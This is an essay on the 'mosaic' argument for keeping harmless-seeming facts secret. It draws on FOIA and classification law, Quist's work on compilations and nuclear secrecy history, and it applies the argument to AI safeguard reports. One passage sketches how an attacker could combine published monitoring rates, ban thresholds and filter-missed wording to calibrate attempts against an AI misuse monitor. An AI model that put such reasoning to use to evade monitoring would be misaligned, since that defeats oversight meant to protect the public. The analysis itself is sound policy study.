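# The mosaic argument for withholding security information, and its use for AI safeguard reports

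## What the mosaic argument claims

According to the mosaic argument, a fact that is harmless on its own should be kept secret because an adversary could combine it with other facts to learn something harmful. US agencies have relied on this argument since the 1970s, mostly to classify documents and refuse requests for government records. AI developers face a similar choice when they decide how much to publish about the protections around their models.

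A dispute over water records illustrates the argument. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, built a $1.7 billion data centre in Bluffdale, Utah, and bought its cooling water from the city. The Utah State Archives' *State Records Committee Decisions & Orders* lists a request from Nate Carlisle, a reporter at The Salt Lake Tribune, for the city's correspondence about the agency and records of the centre's daily water use. The city refused. Gizmodo's *Why the NSA Is Even Keeping Its Water Bill a Secret* quotes a letter in which David Sherman, an associate director of the NSA, argued that from the rate of water use "one could ultimately determine the computing power and capabilities" of the centre, and from those, how much intelligence the agency was collecting. Gizmodo later reported that Bluffdale's attorney said someone could work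 out the centre's electrical power from its water use, and its computing power from its electrical power.

In March 2014 the State Records Committee, which heard appeals under Utah's open-records law, voted 5–0 to order Bluffdale to release the NSA data center's water records. One member thought the figures would not endanger the NSA, and another said the water belonged to the public, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Committee orders Bluffdale to release NSA data center water records*.

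The bills showed that monthly use had peaked in July 2013 at 6.2 million gallons, the Associated Press reported, which is about 200,000 gallons a day. The US Army Corps of Engineers had predicted a million gallons a day. James Bamford, who has written several books on the NSA, guessed from the gap that the centre was not fully running. NSA officials had refused to comment on whether it was.

The city was partly right. An outsider did combine a mundane number with a public one and infer something the agency had not disclosed, but it was not what Sherman's letter had warned about. Nine months before the vote, Michigan Public (2013) had carried a report in which the NSA gave the centre's power requirement, 65 megawatts, as a measure of its computing power. Anyone estimating the centre's capacity could start from that figure instead of water use, which is a poor guide to power because data centres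 differ in how they cool their machines.

### The five premises

Sherman's letter spells out one inference and takes a good deal else for granted. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises.

1. Combined items can reveal something harmful that none of them reveals alone.
2. An adversary has the other items, or can get them, and will combine them.
3. Withholding this item would prevent or seriously delay the result.
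4. The holder of the information is the right judge of this.
5. The harm avoided outweighs what the public loses.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. David Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, the first detailed study of the argument, calls it "essentially valid" but objects to how agencies have applied it. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, similarly considers the theory uncontroversial as a description of the world, but notes that people usually offer it as an argument for doing something. Justifying a decision about a particular record also requires the other four premises, which are easy to leave out.

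Premise 2 assumes an adversary who has the right pieces of information and the patience to fit them together. A figure in gallons is useless to someone who cannot convert it into megawatts or has no interest in the answer. Whether real adversaries work this way is an empirical question.

Premise 3 concerns the single item rather than the whole set, which premise 1 covered. Even if the mosaic is real and the adversary is diligent, the item may make no difference, because the adversary already has the picture or can complete it some other way. The test is marginal harm, the extra harm from releasing this item given what the adversary already knows or can find out. The water bills' marginal harm was close to nil for the centre's total capacity once the 65-megawatt figure was out. It was larger for the question of whether the machines were switched on, since the NSA was refusing to say.

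Unlike the other premises, premise 4 concerns who decides, and it can be false even if the others are true. An agency may be right about the danger of one record and still be a bad judge of records in general, because it is blamed for leaks but bears none of the harm from needless secrecy. Premise 4 can also keep the other premises from being examined, because if the holder's word is final, nobody outside checks whether the adversary exists or whether the item matters.

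Premise 5 concerns what the public loses through secrecy, and in Bluffdale that loss is unusually easy to see. Utah is the second-driest American state, and the city was selling the water on its taxpayers' behalf. Large customers there typically paid $3.25 per thousand gallons above a monthly threshold, while the city had offered the NSA a flat $2.05, by Gizmodo's account. The released records showed that the agency was in fact paying more than either rate. Under its contract it was making minimum payments of about $29,000 a month in July 2013, which for 6.2 million gallons works out at nearly $4.70 per thousand. Residents could not have known this without the bills, and they had reason to care, since a state legislator was proposing to cut off the centre's water.

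A mosaic claim is more demanding than it sounds because all five premises must hold at once, but they do hold for some records.

### Two court decisions

The argument gained its legal standing from a passage in a court case over the writing of Victor Marchetti, who worked for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from 1955 to 1969. Marchetti signed an agreement not to reveal classified information and rose to be executive assistant to the deputy director. After resigning, he published a novel about a fictional intelligence agency, criticised the CIA in The Nation, and offered Esquire and six other publishers an article that the government said contained secrets. The government sued to make him submit such writing for approval before publication.

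In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, largely upheld that demand. The CIA could block only material that was classified and not already public, and it had to answer within thirty days. The court also explained why judges should not ask whether material was correctly classified. It wrote that the significance of one item may depend on many others, and that "[w]hat may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone with a broad view of the scene. It added that courts are ill-equipped to learn enough about foreign intelligence to review such decisions.

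Here the court used premise 1 to support premise 4. It went directly from a fact about information to a conclusion about who should judge it, without ruling on any particular sentence of Marchetti's or needing to consider who might combine which pieces of information. Judge Craven, who agreed with the rest of the opinion, objected to this inference. Craven was willing to presume that a classification was reasonable and to make the challenger prove by clear and convincing evidence that it was arbitrary, but could not accept "a flat rule that it may never be attempted".

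Later events give Craven's objection some support. The government first ordered 339 deletions from Marchetti's book, but the CIA cut the list to 168 after negotiating with his lawyers, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*. It is unclear how many of the abandoned deletions rested on mosaic reasoning. Still, the CIA gave up about half its list under pressure, so its original judgments were not infallible.

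The image of the mosaic appears in the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Twenty-seven people and organisations who had opposed the Vietnam War sued the NSA and other agencies, alleging that the NSA had intercepted their international messages without warrants. To pursue their case, they needed the government to admit or deny the interceptions. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to keep evidence out of a lawsuit on national security grounds. The plaintiffs replied that a simple yes or no would reveal nothing about how the NSA worked.

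The court called this reply naive. It reasoned that if a foreign organisation had corresponded with several of the plaintiffs and learned which of them the NSA had intercepted, it could compare them with the rest and get valuable information about which circuits the agency was monitoring, and by what methods. The court said that intelligence gathering is "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to a cloak-and-dagger affair. It then quoted the passage from *Marchetti* and held that courts owe such claims of privilege the "utmost deference", meaning that they accept the government's judgement of harm without deciding the question afresh.

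*Halkin* is better reasoned. The court identified a kind of adversary, the other pieces that adversary would already hold (its own correspondence) and the conclusion it could draw, so a reader can check each step and find it plausible. The court did not give the plaintiffs' loss the same attention. It described the privilege as absolute, which leaves nothing to weigh under premise 5, and people who may well have been victims of illegal surveillance could not pursue their claims.

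As the court noted in *Halkin*, neither case arose under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires federal agencies to release records on request. But according to Just Security, the theory's most familiar uses are now classifying documents and resisting FOIA requests. Pozen found that agencies asserted it more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Two other ideas go by the same name. In investment research, "mosaic theory" is the lawful practice of valuing a company by combining public information with non-public details too minor to count as inside information. In search-and-seizure law, it is the view that prolonged surveillance can amount to a search even if no single observation does. In that setting, the government tends to argue against considering the observations together.

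### Classification and FOIA

Classifying information means officially declaring that its release would damage national security and restricting it to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels according to the harm an official could reasonably expect from disclosure: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The order also lets officials classify some compilations of individually unclassified items.

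Under FOIA, anyone may ask a federal agency for a record without giving a reason, and the agency must release it unless one of nine exemptions applies. Schulhofer gives the rationale for access in *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act*: "Information is the fulcrum on which every form of accountability turns." Exemption 1 covers properly classified records. Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects, such as those revealing intelligence sources and methods. Other exemptions cover trade secrets and law-enforcement files, among other things. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must still release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part, a duty known as segregability.

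A requester whom the agency turns down can appeal within the agency and then sue in federal district court. There the agency carries the burden of proof, and the judge decides the matter afresh and may read the disputed records in private. These rules favor the requester, but national-security cases seldom work that way in practice. The agency files an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an official explains what harm release would cause, and the court gives it "substantial weight", the phrase *Halkin* took from the congressional report on the 1974 amendments to FOIA. A mosaic claim is typically a paragraph in such an affidavit. The requester then has to dispute how much a record they have not read would add to a picture the agency will not describe.

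FOIA applies only to federal agencies, so it doesn't require private companies to publish anything. Carlisle requested the water bills under Utah's open-records law.

### Safeguard reports

That last point matters for AI developers, most of which are private companies. Here, "safeguard report" means any document in which a developer describes and assesses its protections against misuse or loss of control. Misuse means people using a model to cause harm, such as by breaking into computer systems or making a weapon. Loss of control means a model acting against the wishes of those who run it. The term includes system cards, which developers publish alongside new models, and risk reports, which explain why the developer considers the remaining danger acceptable. A typical report might cover filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of user accounts, tests of whether the model evades oversight,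 and security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system).

Customers read these reports to decide what they can safely build on. Researchers, journalists and regulators read them to judge whether the developer's confidence is justified, and competitors read them for ideas. Anyone who wants to defeat the protections can also read the public version. A developer may therefore redact that version and show a fuller one to an external reviewer, a body that publishes its opinion of what it read.

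The mosaic argument applies naturally to such a report. Suppose one passage gives the share of conversations that a monitoring system examines, another gives the number of warnings that lead to a ban, and an academic paper describes the kind of wording that similar filters tend to miss. None of these explains how to carry out an attack, but a patient attacker who had all three could estimate how many attempts to risk on each account and how to phrase them. A developer who blacks out the number of warnings for that reason is making the argument Sherman made about the water bill, which depends on the same five premises.

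A developer can redact a report it chose to publish without anyone's agreement. Bluffdale had to defend its refusal before a state committee and lost. A federal agency has to fit its refusal into one of nine exemptions and may have to defend it in court. The developer faces no comparable hearing under FOIA, so premise 4 holds without anyone having to argue for it.

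## When a collection reveals more than its parts

Premise 1 holds for only some collections. A telephone directory reveals nothing about a town that its separate entries don't, but a list of every army unit's shortages might show that the army could not fight. In *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the US nuclear site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, traces some of the disagreement among classification specialists to loose use of the word "compilation". He wanted a rule that other officers could apply consistently.

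### Compilation, association and inference

A compilation is a collection of existing items, each of which the holder would release on its own. An example is a list of the titles of all the reports an agency sent to a public technical library in a year. A clerk could copy the list from the library's catalogue, so it saves time but contains no fact that isn't in the catalogue.

An association is a link between two items that is itself sensitive. Suppose a handbook gives the melting point of an alloy, and a navy announces that it is building a submarine. A reader could know everything about the alloy and a good deal about the submarine without knowing that the navy is using this alloy for the submarine's hull.

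Inference means working out a withheld fact from released ones. A payroll database might hide individual salaries but let users look up totals. If six people in an office earn $480,000 together, and five of them earn $390,000 together, a user who looks up both totals can work out that the sixth earns $90,000.

Designers of secure databases have to write these differences into software, so they define them formally. They call it an aggregation problem when a set of records needs stronger protection than any single record in it, and an inference problem when a user can deduce a hidden value from the values the system shows. Inference is much easier to check, because anyone who alleges it has to name the hidden fact and the steps that lead to it, as with the sixth salary. Someone who alleges aggregation need only assert that the set is more sensitive than its members, and nobody can tell whether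 they are right unless they can say what a reader would learn from the set. Outsiders could argue with Sherman's letter about the Bluffdale water bills because it alleged an inference, from gallons of water to computing power.

### Marginal harm

Marginal harm, the test for premise 3, can be written as a formula. Let K be everything the adversary knows, and let h(K) be the harm we should expect from an adversary who knows it. Then the marginal harm of releasing item x is

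h(K + x) − h(K).

This is zero if K already contains x. If x is the only thing the adversary was missing, it can equal the total damage, even if x looks unremarkable.

Here is a simple case. A depot sends out unmarked lorries, most of them full of office furniture. There are three facts about it that a thief might learn:

- The next lorry leaves at 4 a.m. on Tuesday.
- The depot's lorries take the river road.
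- The next load is plutonium.

A thief who knows a lorry's time and road can stop it, but has no reason to without knowing its load. A thief who knows the time and the load but not the road can attack only at the depot's gate, where the guards are. One who knows the road and the load but not the time would have to watch the road for weeks. We can treat each of these pairs of facts as harmless and set the harm from knowing all three at 90.

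If the depot releases the time, then the road, then the load, the marginal harms are 0, 0 and 90, so the load looks like the dangerous fact. If it releases the road last, the road looks like the dangerous one. Each fact comes last in two of the six possible orders, so averaging over the orders gives each fact a harm of 30. But that average doesn't match any actual decision, because the person deciding faces a harm of 0 for the first and second releases and 90 for the third.

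So marginal harm shows that the depot must withhold something, but not which fact. Withholding any one of the three would be enough. The sensible choice is a fact that the public can do without and the thief can't easily find out. The road is probably the wrong fact to withhold, since anyone who lives on it can see the lorries.

The case also shows how careful officials can go wrong. Suppose three offices hold one fact each. At the same time, each office checks what is already public, correctly finds that adding its own fact would do no harm, and publishes it. The thief then has all three. To prevent this, each office needed to know what the other two were about to release. A central reviewer who sees all the pending releases has that advantage, which is a point in favour of premise 4.

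### The rule in the executive order

US classification rules contain a version of premise 1. Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's ordinary standards for classification and that the individual items do not otherwise reveal.

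The first condition is stricter than it looks. Under the ordinary standards, an official with original authority to classify information must make the decision. The information must belong to the government or be under its control, and it must concern one of a list of subjects, such as military plans, intelligence methods or the weaknesses of installations. The official must also be able "to identify or describe the damage" that disclosure would do, and must leave the information unclassified if there is significant doubt. Someone who classifies a list therefore has to know what relationship the list reveals and what harm would follow, rather than just have a general worry that it might help somebody.

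The second condition is ambiguous. If it refers to the items one at a time, a list of report titles that shows a trend in weapons research can qualify, because no single title shows the trend. If it refers to the items taken together, hardly any plain list could qualify, because the entries together reveal whatever the list reveals. The first reading is more natural, and it gives the section a practical effect.

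Neither condition addresses the objection that an adversary might collect the same unclassified items and make the list without help. An official could consider this under the general requirement that disclosure be reasonably likely to cause damage, but section 1.7(e) does not require it. The section requires officials to establish premise 1 with some care but leaves premises 2 and 3 largely to their judgment.

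The order is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) supervises classification across the government. In August 2026 its director described the order as the source of the rules for all three levels of secrecy, in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). ISOO's list of notices, updated in November 2026, still includes one from 2017 that clarifies classification by compilation. Under *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), the Department of Defense (DoD) requires senior classifiers to decide which compilations to classify and to record their decisions in a classification guide, which tells everyone else on a programme what to mark secret.

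The wording of section 1.7(e) is older than the Obama order. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long followed government secrecy, quotes the same sentence from the previous order in a report on a dozen instructions that the Chief of Naval Operations issued in July 2008. The instructions told Navy classifiers to consider classification by compilation "due to the large volume of data" on the Navy's networks and websites. The Federation objected that the policy lends itself to misuse because it is even more subjective than ordinary classification. The Navy's reason illustrates the risk, because a large volume of data makes damaging inferences more likely but isn't itself an association or relationship. An official who cites volume has not yet said what the data reveal.

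### Quist's case against classifying compilations

Quist wrote before section 1.7(e) existed in this form. DoD already classified some compilations, and Quist agreed with the specialists who thought it should not. Under Quist's rule, a compilation should be unclassified if all its components, including its context, are unclassified and the compiler has added no substantive information. Guarding something an adversary can put together without spying wastes money and leads people to take classification markings less seriously. Quist could cite a committee of a former assistant secretary of defense and four retired senior officers, which in 1956 called DoD's classification of such compilations an "attempt to do the impossible".

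The main support for the rule is the keystone principle, which Quist took from the Department of Energy's classification guides. Under this principle, officials must not divide a secret into parts that are all unclassified. Quist compares a secret to a classified drawing cut into a jigsaw puzzle. Officials may release many of the pieces, but they must hold back at least one key piece so that nobody can complete the picture. So if every piece really is unclassified, combining them can't reveal a secret. When a compilation does reveal one, somebody has misjudged a piece, and the remedy is to classify that piece.

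The principle comes from the nuclear programme. In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission told its classifiers that a "compilation of unclassified information is unclassified", and that if an area is secret, some of the data in it must be secret too. A 1959 bulletin described two ways that harmless-looking data could reveal something secret. Technical data might be harmless until a reader learned which programme they belonged to, so the Commission advised classifying whatever showed the connection. Individual shipping records might each cover too little material to matter but add up to a significant total. In that case, it advised classifying enough of the records that nobody could work out the total from the rest.

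Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes nuclear secrets, which have their own legal basis, as the most notable exception to a system that otherwise rests almost entirely on executive orders. The Department of Energy's version of the keystone principle refers only to information classified under the Atomic Energy Act, so Quist was proposing to extend a nuclear rule beyond nuclear information.

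When a list of report titles reveals a trend in weapons research, section 1.7(e) lets an official classify the list but leave the individual titles unclassified. A foreign analyst can still find the trend by collecting the titles one by one, and the people who lose access to the list are those without the time to do this. Quist would instead classify some of the titles or admit that the trend is not a secret.

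This makes Quist less of an opponent of the mosaic argument than the 1991 paper might suggest. The mosaic argument likewise recommends classifying a title that is harmless in itself because of what it would reveal alongside other titles. Quist quotes the mosaic passages from *Marchetti* and *Halkin* with approval, to support the view that classifiers should assume a reader who is expert in the field and knows everything already released. Quist rejects the half-measure of keeping the collection secret while releasing everything in it.

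#### What the compiler adds

Quist's rule has an exception for compilations to which someone has added substantive value. A map of land ownership in a township, copied from public records, has no such added value, and neither does a table of road distances between cities. Both are useful, but clerks could make them. The *Handbook of Chemistry and Physics* has added value because experts chose which measurements to trust, and their judgement is new information. If that judgement is sensitive, officials can classify it as they would any other fact, without needing a special theory of compilations.

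This test works well in most cases, but it depends too much on expertise, because some additions require none. If a clerk copies out a list and writes "complete" at the top, the reader learns that there are no other items, which no single item on the list shows. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, which Quist quotes, treats compilations of unclassified information as generally unclassified, but allows that the completeness of the information, or the fact that it represents an official evaluation, may be classified. A better test is whether the compilation contains a fact that a reader could not get from the items.

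#### Whether zero plus zero is zero

Quist also argues from arithmetic. Suppose that releasing one item at the lowest classification level, Confidential, does 1 unit of damage. Releasing an unclassified item does none, by definition. Any number of zeros adds up to zero, so a compilation of unclassified items can do no damage.

The sum is right only if harm is additive, meaning that the harm from a set of items equals the total harm from the separate items. In the lorry case, each fact is harmless on its own, but the harm from all three together is 90. Quist's arithmetic therefore depends on rejecting Premise 1, which is the claim that such cases exist.

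The harm from releasing a collection can also be less than the sum of the harms from releasing each item alone. Quist recognises this in a footnote about a list of 100 access codes. If each code opens the same computer system, releasing all 100 does little more damage than releasing one. Another footnote gives a different exception, for officials who weigh risks against benefits. Suppose that each of ten reports carries a risk of 1, and that each gives the public the same benefit, worth 2. Any one report is worth releasing, but releasing all ten raises the risk to 10 while the benefit stays at 2.

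Yet Quist's conclusion can be rescued by changing what the zeros measure. Quist tells classifiers to assume a reader who knows all the related information that is already out. An official who follows that advice isn't measuring the harm of an item on its own, but its marginal harm given everything released so far. Marginal harms do add up. If K₀ is what the adversary knew at the start, and K₁, K₂ and so on up to Kₙ are what it knows after each release, then

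h(Kₙ) − h(K₀) = [h(K₁) − h(K₀)] + [h(K₂) − h(K₁)] + … + [h(Kₙ) − h(Kₙ₋₁)],

because every term in the middle cancels. If each bracket is zero, the total is zero. In the lorry case the last bracket is 90, so the official who reaches the third fact should refuse to release it, and there will never be a harmful compilation of unclassified items.

This works only if somebody keeps K up to date, which the three offices that published on the same Monday did not do. Classification guides have a similar weakness because officials write them in advance for other people to apply. DoD requires its classifiers to review their guides every five years, or sooner if policy or the programme changes significantly. An item that was harmless when the guide came out may reveal something sensitive four years later when combined with other information, and the guide will still list it as unclassified.

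The keystone principle holds whether or not harm is additive. If a set of items would together reveal a secret, protecting the secret requires withholding at least one of them. The principle doesn't determine which item to withhold, and withholding one may not be enough. It also doesn't help if an adversary can find the missing item some other way.

#### Substantial effort

One objection to this argument is that an adversary who could make a compilation might still benefit from getting it ready-made. Governments already classify some scientific data for that reason. An adversary could obtain the data by well-known methods, but would have to spend money and staff time that it might otherwise put to more harmful use. Quist therefore considered an exception for compilations that took substantial effort to produce. A Manhattan Project guideline of 15 person-years was available as a threshold.

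Quist rejected the exception for two reasons. First, obtaining scientific data takes expertise, while making a plain compilation takes only labour. Second, most American courts did not grant copyright for labour alone, and trade-secret law protected a combination of publicly known processes only if it was unique and gave its owner an advantage.

Neither reason is convincing. Copyright and trade-secret law determine who may profit from a piece of work, which has little to do with how much an enemy gains by getting it free. The expertise required shouldn't matter either. If delaying an adversary by 15 years is a good reason to classify a physicist's measurements, it's also a good reason to classify a list that would take a clerk 15 years to compile. A better argument for Quist would have been that such lists are rare. They are probably rarer now than in 1991, because software does much of the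 copying and sorting that once took clerks years.

### Sixty items, fifty items and 500 silos

Quist also used the damage scale to ask whether many items at one level could add up to a higher level. Suppose that releasing a Confidential item does 1 unit of damage, a Secret item 100 and a Top Secret item 10,000. Then 100 different Confidential items do as much damage as one Secret item, and a document that contains them all should be Secret. Likewise, a document that contains 100 Secret items or 10,000 Confidential ones should be Top Secret.

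Quist thought this rule sound in theory but unworkable. Suppose two Confidential reports contain 60 and 50 items, with no overlap. Neither reaches 100, so both stay Confidential. An employee with only a Confidential clearance may read either report, but one who reads both knows 110 items and so holds Secret information without permission. Quist wondered whether the security department should then request a higher clearance for the employee or reprimand whoever handed over the second report. If 20 items appeared in both reports, the total would be only 90 and there would be no breach, but a librarian would have to compare the reports to find that out.

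Any policy based on compilations faces a difficulty, because officials mark documents but the danger lies in what a person knows after reading several of them. An agency can mark a list Secret, but someone who has read the items separately already knows what it contains.

E. Smith posed a puzzle about missile silos in 1982 that shows another difficulty, and Quist repeats it in a later version of *Classification of Compilations of Information*. Suppose the location of any one silo is unclassified, but the locations of all 500 are classified. It is then unclear whether a list of 23, 498 or 499 locations should be classified. At some number, adding one more location must turn an unclassified list into a classified one, even though that location differs from the others only in being added last, as with the third fact about the lorry.

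How to treat a list of 23 locations depends on how the harm grows as locations are added. Suppose it grows evenly, and disclosing the full list would do 100 units of damage on Quist's scale. Each location then adds 0.2 units, which is too little to make it Confidential but more than zero, so an official who calls it harmless is rounding down. Five locations reach 1 unit, the threshold for Confidential, and 23 reach 4.6. Alternatively, suppose most of the harm comes from the last few locations, because an enemy planning to destroy the whole force at once needs to find nearly all of it. Then disclosing 23 might be harmless. Saying that the locations are unclassified singly and classified together doesn't show which of these is true, so it doesn't settle what to do with 23.

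The keystone principle needs the Commission's 1959 addition about totals to work for the silos, because hiding one silo out of 500 protects very little. If each location adds the same harm, officials who want to keep the total below the Confidential threshold can release only four locations (0.8 units) and must withhold the other 496. In effect, they must either treat silo locations as secret or give up on protecting the list.

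Real classification guides have contained rules with the same flaw. Under some guides for communications-security equipment, an inventory report for certain materials was unclassified, but a "substantially complete" list of those materials at a facility was classified. Quist objected that nobody could say whether the phrase meant 75%, 85%, 95% or 99% of the total. Whoever applied the guide would have to pick a number, and so make a classification decision they had no authority to make. The agency may have been protecting something real, because an outsider who gathers the separate reports doesn't know whether there are more to find, and a list that the agency calls complete would remove that doubt. But the agency could have avoided this by not saying that the list was complete.

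### Four lawsuits

Quist tested the rule on four cases in which people had asked for compilations under FOIA. Two concerned DoD's Technical Abstract Bulletins, which listed reports on military research. DoD issued the indexes to these bulletins unclassified for several years, then began to classify them on the ground that the titles, though unclassified, together showed where defence research was heading.

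In *Florence v. Department of Defense* (1976), a federal district court ordered DoD to release all the unclassified entries in an index. Every title was unclassified, so DoD released the whole document. Quist counts this as support for the rule, which recommends the same outcome, but the court never decided whether DoD had been wrong to classify the compilation.

The bulletins came back to court in *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987), a case brought by a Quaker peace organisation. This time the appeals court accepted that a compilation of unclassified items could be classified. Quist points out that the court described the theory as classification in context, which sounds more like classifying an association, and nobody disputes that officials may do that. His reading is generous, since the decision went against the rule on the main point.

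The same court did, however, identify the important question, which was whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in a catalogue available in public libraries. It set aside the judgment for DoD and sent the case back, partly to find out. If they did appear there, an adversary could already have read them, and releasing the bulletins would have done less additional harm. By the time the district court took up the case again, DoD had replaced the bulletins with a publication that left out some of their contents. The plaintiff argued that this showed DoD could separate out the sensitive parts, and asked for the rest of the old bulletins. The court refused. Its reasons are unknown because it filed no written opinion, and Quist learned of the result from the plaintiff's lawyer.

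*Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978) concerned a request for the number and exact titles of two series of presidential policy memoranda issued since Richard Nixon took office on 20 January 1969. When the council refused to release the full list, which included classified and unclassified titles, the requester asked for only the unclassified ones. The council refused again. Its staff secretary swore that a foreign analyst could use these titles to identify the issues that gravely concerned the United States and learn how the president dealt with them. The court upheld the refusal.

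Quist reconciles this with the rule by arguing that the list gave the titles in chronological order, with dates, and that the dates were substantive information. The opinion offers some support for this, because the court left the requester free to ask for any document that listed the unclassified titles in "scrambled" order. But sorting titles by date is clerical work, like alphabetizing names, which Quist treats as adding nothing. The better explanation is that the link between a title and its date was itself sensitive. A title shows that the White House studied a subject, and the date shows which event prompted the study. On that view, *Halperin* is about associations, and the court could have reached the same result without any theory of compilations.

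The hardest case for Quist is *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982). A newspaper reporter asked for the Army's ratings of its 168 major combat units in four areas of resources, 672 ratings in all. An Army regulation stated unequivocally that the ratings of a single unit were unclassified. The Army said that the regulation covered only the raw data behind the ratings, and that in any case the full set was a compilation with an "added factor" of sensitivity.

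The district court ordered the Army to release the ratings, reasoning that 168 people could each ask for one unit's rating. The Army replied that it would have noticed such a scheme early on and refused the requests. That reply weakened its position, since an agency that would refuse to release single ratings does not regard them as unclassified. But the appeals court reversed, deferring to the Army's reading of its own regulation and accepting sworn statements from three generals that the Army had always treated the ratings as classified.

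Quist maintains that the decision is consistent with the rule, because the court found an added factor and the rule allows for added information. But Quist takes this back in a footnote. The generals feared that a reader could work out the Army's combat potential from the ratings, and Quist observes that the reader would be deducing it from the individual items, without the compiler having added it. If the footnote is right, *Taylor* contradicts the rule. *Taylor* is also the clearest example of premise 1 among the four. One battalion's shortage of spare parts means little, but an enemy might learn when and where to attack from the pattern across 168 units.

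The Army's change to its regulation fitted the keystone principle better than its legal argument did. Immediately after first refusing the reporter's request, the Army made the ratings of a single unit Confidential. If the overall picture was worth protecting, this was the right way to do it, because a requester could no longer collect the picture unit by unit. But because the Army made the change only after someone had asked for the records, it was bound to look like an excuse. Agencies can still classify information after receiving a FOIA request for it, but section 1.7(d) of the Obama administration's order now requires them to decide on each document separately, with the personal involvement of the agency's head, deputy head or designated senior official, or under their direction.

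## Whether adversaries assemble scattered facts

Fears like the generals' in *Taylor* depend on premise 2, that an adversary has the other pieces or can get them, and will put them together. Spies who do this don't usually disclose it, so most of the evidence shows what people can do rather than what adversaries have done. The best evidence comes from cases in which someone tried to assemble a secret and a person who already knew it could check the result.

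### Three physicists and a library

By early 1964 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American officials wondered how hard it would be for a fifth, or an "Nth", to design one. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a nuclear weapons design laboratory in Livermore, California, tested this by asking two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

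According to *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and about all Selden knew of explosives was that TNT was one. The rules let them read anything unclassified and ask the laboratory for calculations and experimental results. They had to ask in writing so that nobody's reaction could steer them. They could also assume that any material could be made into any shape, so the experiment didn't test manufacturing.

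The design took three person-years of mostly part-time work. The physicists chose a plutonium implosion bomb, although they believed they could have finished a simpler uranium design much sooner. One reason they gave was that implosion was the more interesting problem. Two reviewers at the laboratory said that a real government might care more about quick results.

The bomb would probably have gone off, but its designers' estimate of the size of the explosion seems unreliable. The laboratory held a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, and Dobson later recalled Frank saying that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang" (National Security Archive, 2025). The explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Frank, who had seen everything, told officials that the experiment had succeeded. But the two reviewers had found that the laboratory's calculations disagreed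 with some of the designers' figures, and they thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Government censors have blacked out most of the technical conclusions, and the Nuclear Museum considers it undetermined whether the design was credible.

This is good evidence for the "can" in premise 2, but only for adversaries with skilled people and ample resources. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also had a laboratory to run their calculations. A real Nth country would then have needed plutonium. The report estimated that a typical reactor and processing plants would cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, so a country that could afford them could also afford three good physicists.

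The designers thought they had two advantages over the scientists who built the first bomb: two decades of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors, and the knowledge that a bomb could be built at all, which officials could not have withheld after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project, had made the same point about that knowledge to Congress in 1945. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes him as testifying that "the big secret" was "that the thing went off".

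Dobson and Selden also kept a log of possible leaks inside the laboratory, which shows how much the value of a remark depends on who makes it. A colleague once told Dobson that the importance of radiation in thermonuclear weapons had surprised him. Dobson cut the conversation short, though the point was already in textbooks. The designers explained that such remarks would have meant nothing from someone ignorant of weapon design, but mattered because the speaker knew the answer. An adversary with a dozen theories may gain more from one insider's hint about which is right than from more books.

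The Department of Energy still withholds the list of public works that the designers read. Each item is unclassified, but the list records which publications turned out to help, which the designers learned after three person-years of work. That is new information under Quist's own test, so the list differs from the secret compilations he opposed. The mosaic argument seems sound here, though the list must be less useful now than it was in 1967.

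### The hydrogen bomb in a magazine

The Nth Country physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, tried only to explain the principle. He was a former Air Force pilot with an economics degree and a few undergraduate science courses. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, commissioned an article from him about nuclear secrecy. He read encyclopedias and declassified material, toured weapons factories with the government's permission, and questioned scientists and officials until their answers fitted together. He concluded that radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel.

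A draft reached the Department of Energy in early 1979, and the government sued to stop publication. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, a doctrine known as "born secret". The government also made a mosaic argument, claiming the power to censor public-domain information if collecting and synthesising it would make it gravely dangerous.

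In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued an injunction against the magazine. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys and so get a hydrogen bomb sooner. This claim about timing was more careful than the government's opponents sometimes acknowledge. Not all government scientists agreed with the suit, and several at Argonne National Laboratory, which worked under contract to the Department of Energy, testified and advised the defendants, as they describe in *Born Secret*.

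The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out his own account of the bomb. The government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on it. *The Progressive* published the article in November, and Morland corrected some details in the next issue.

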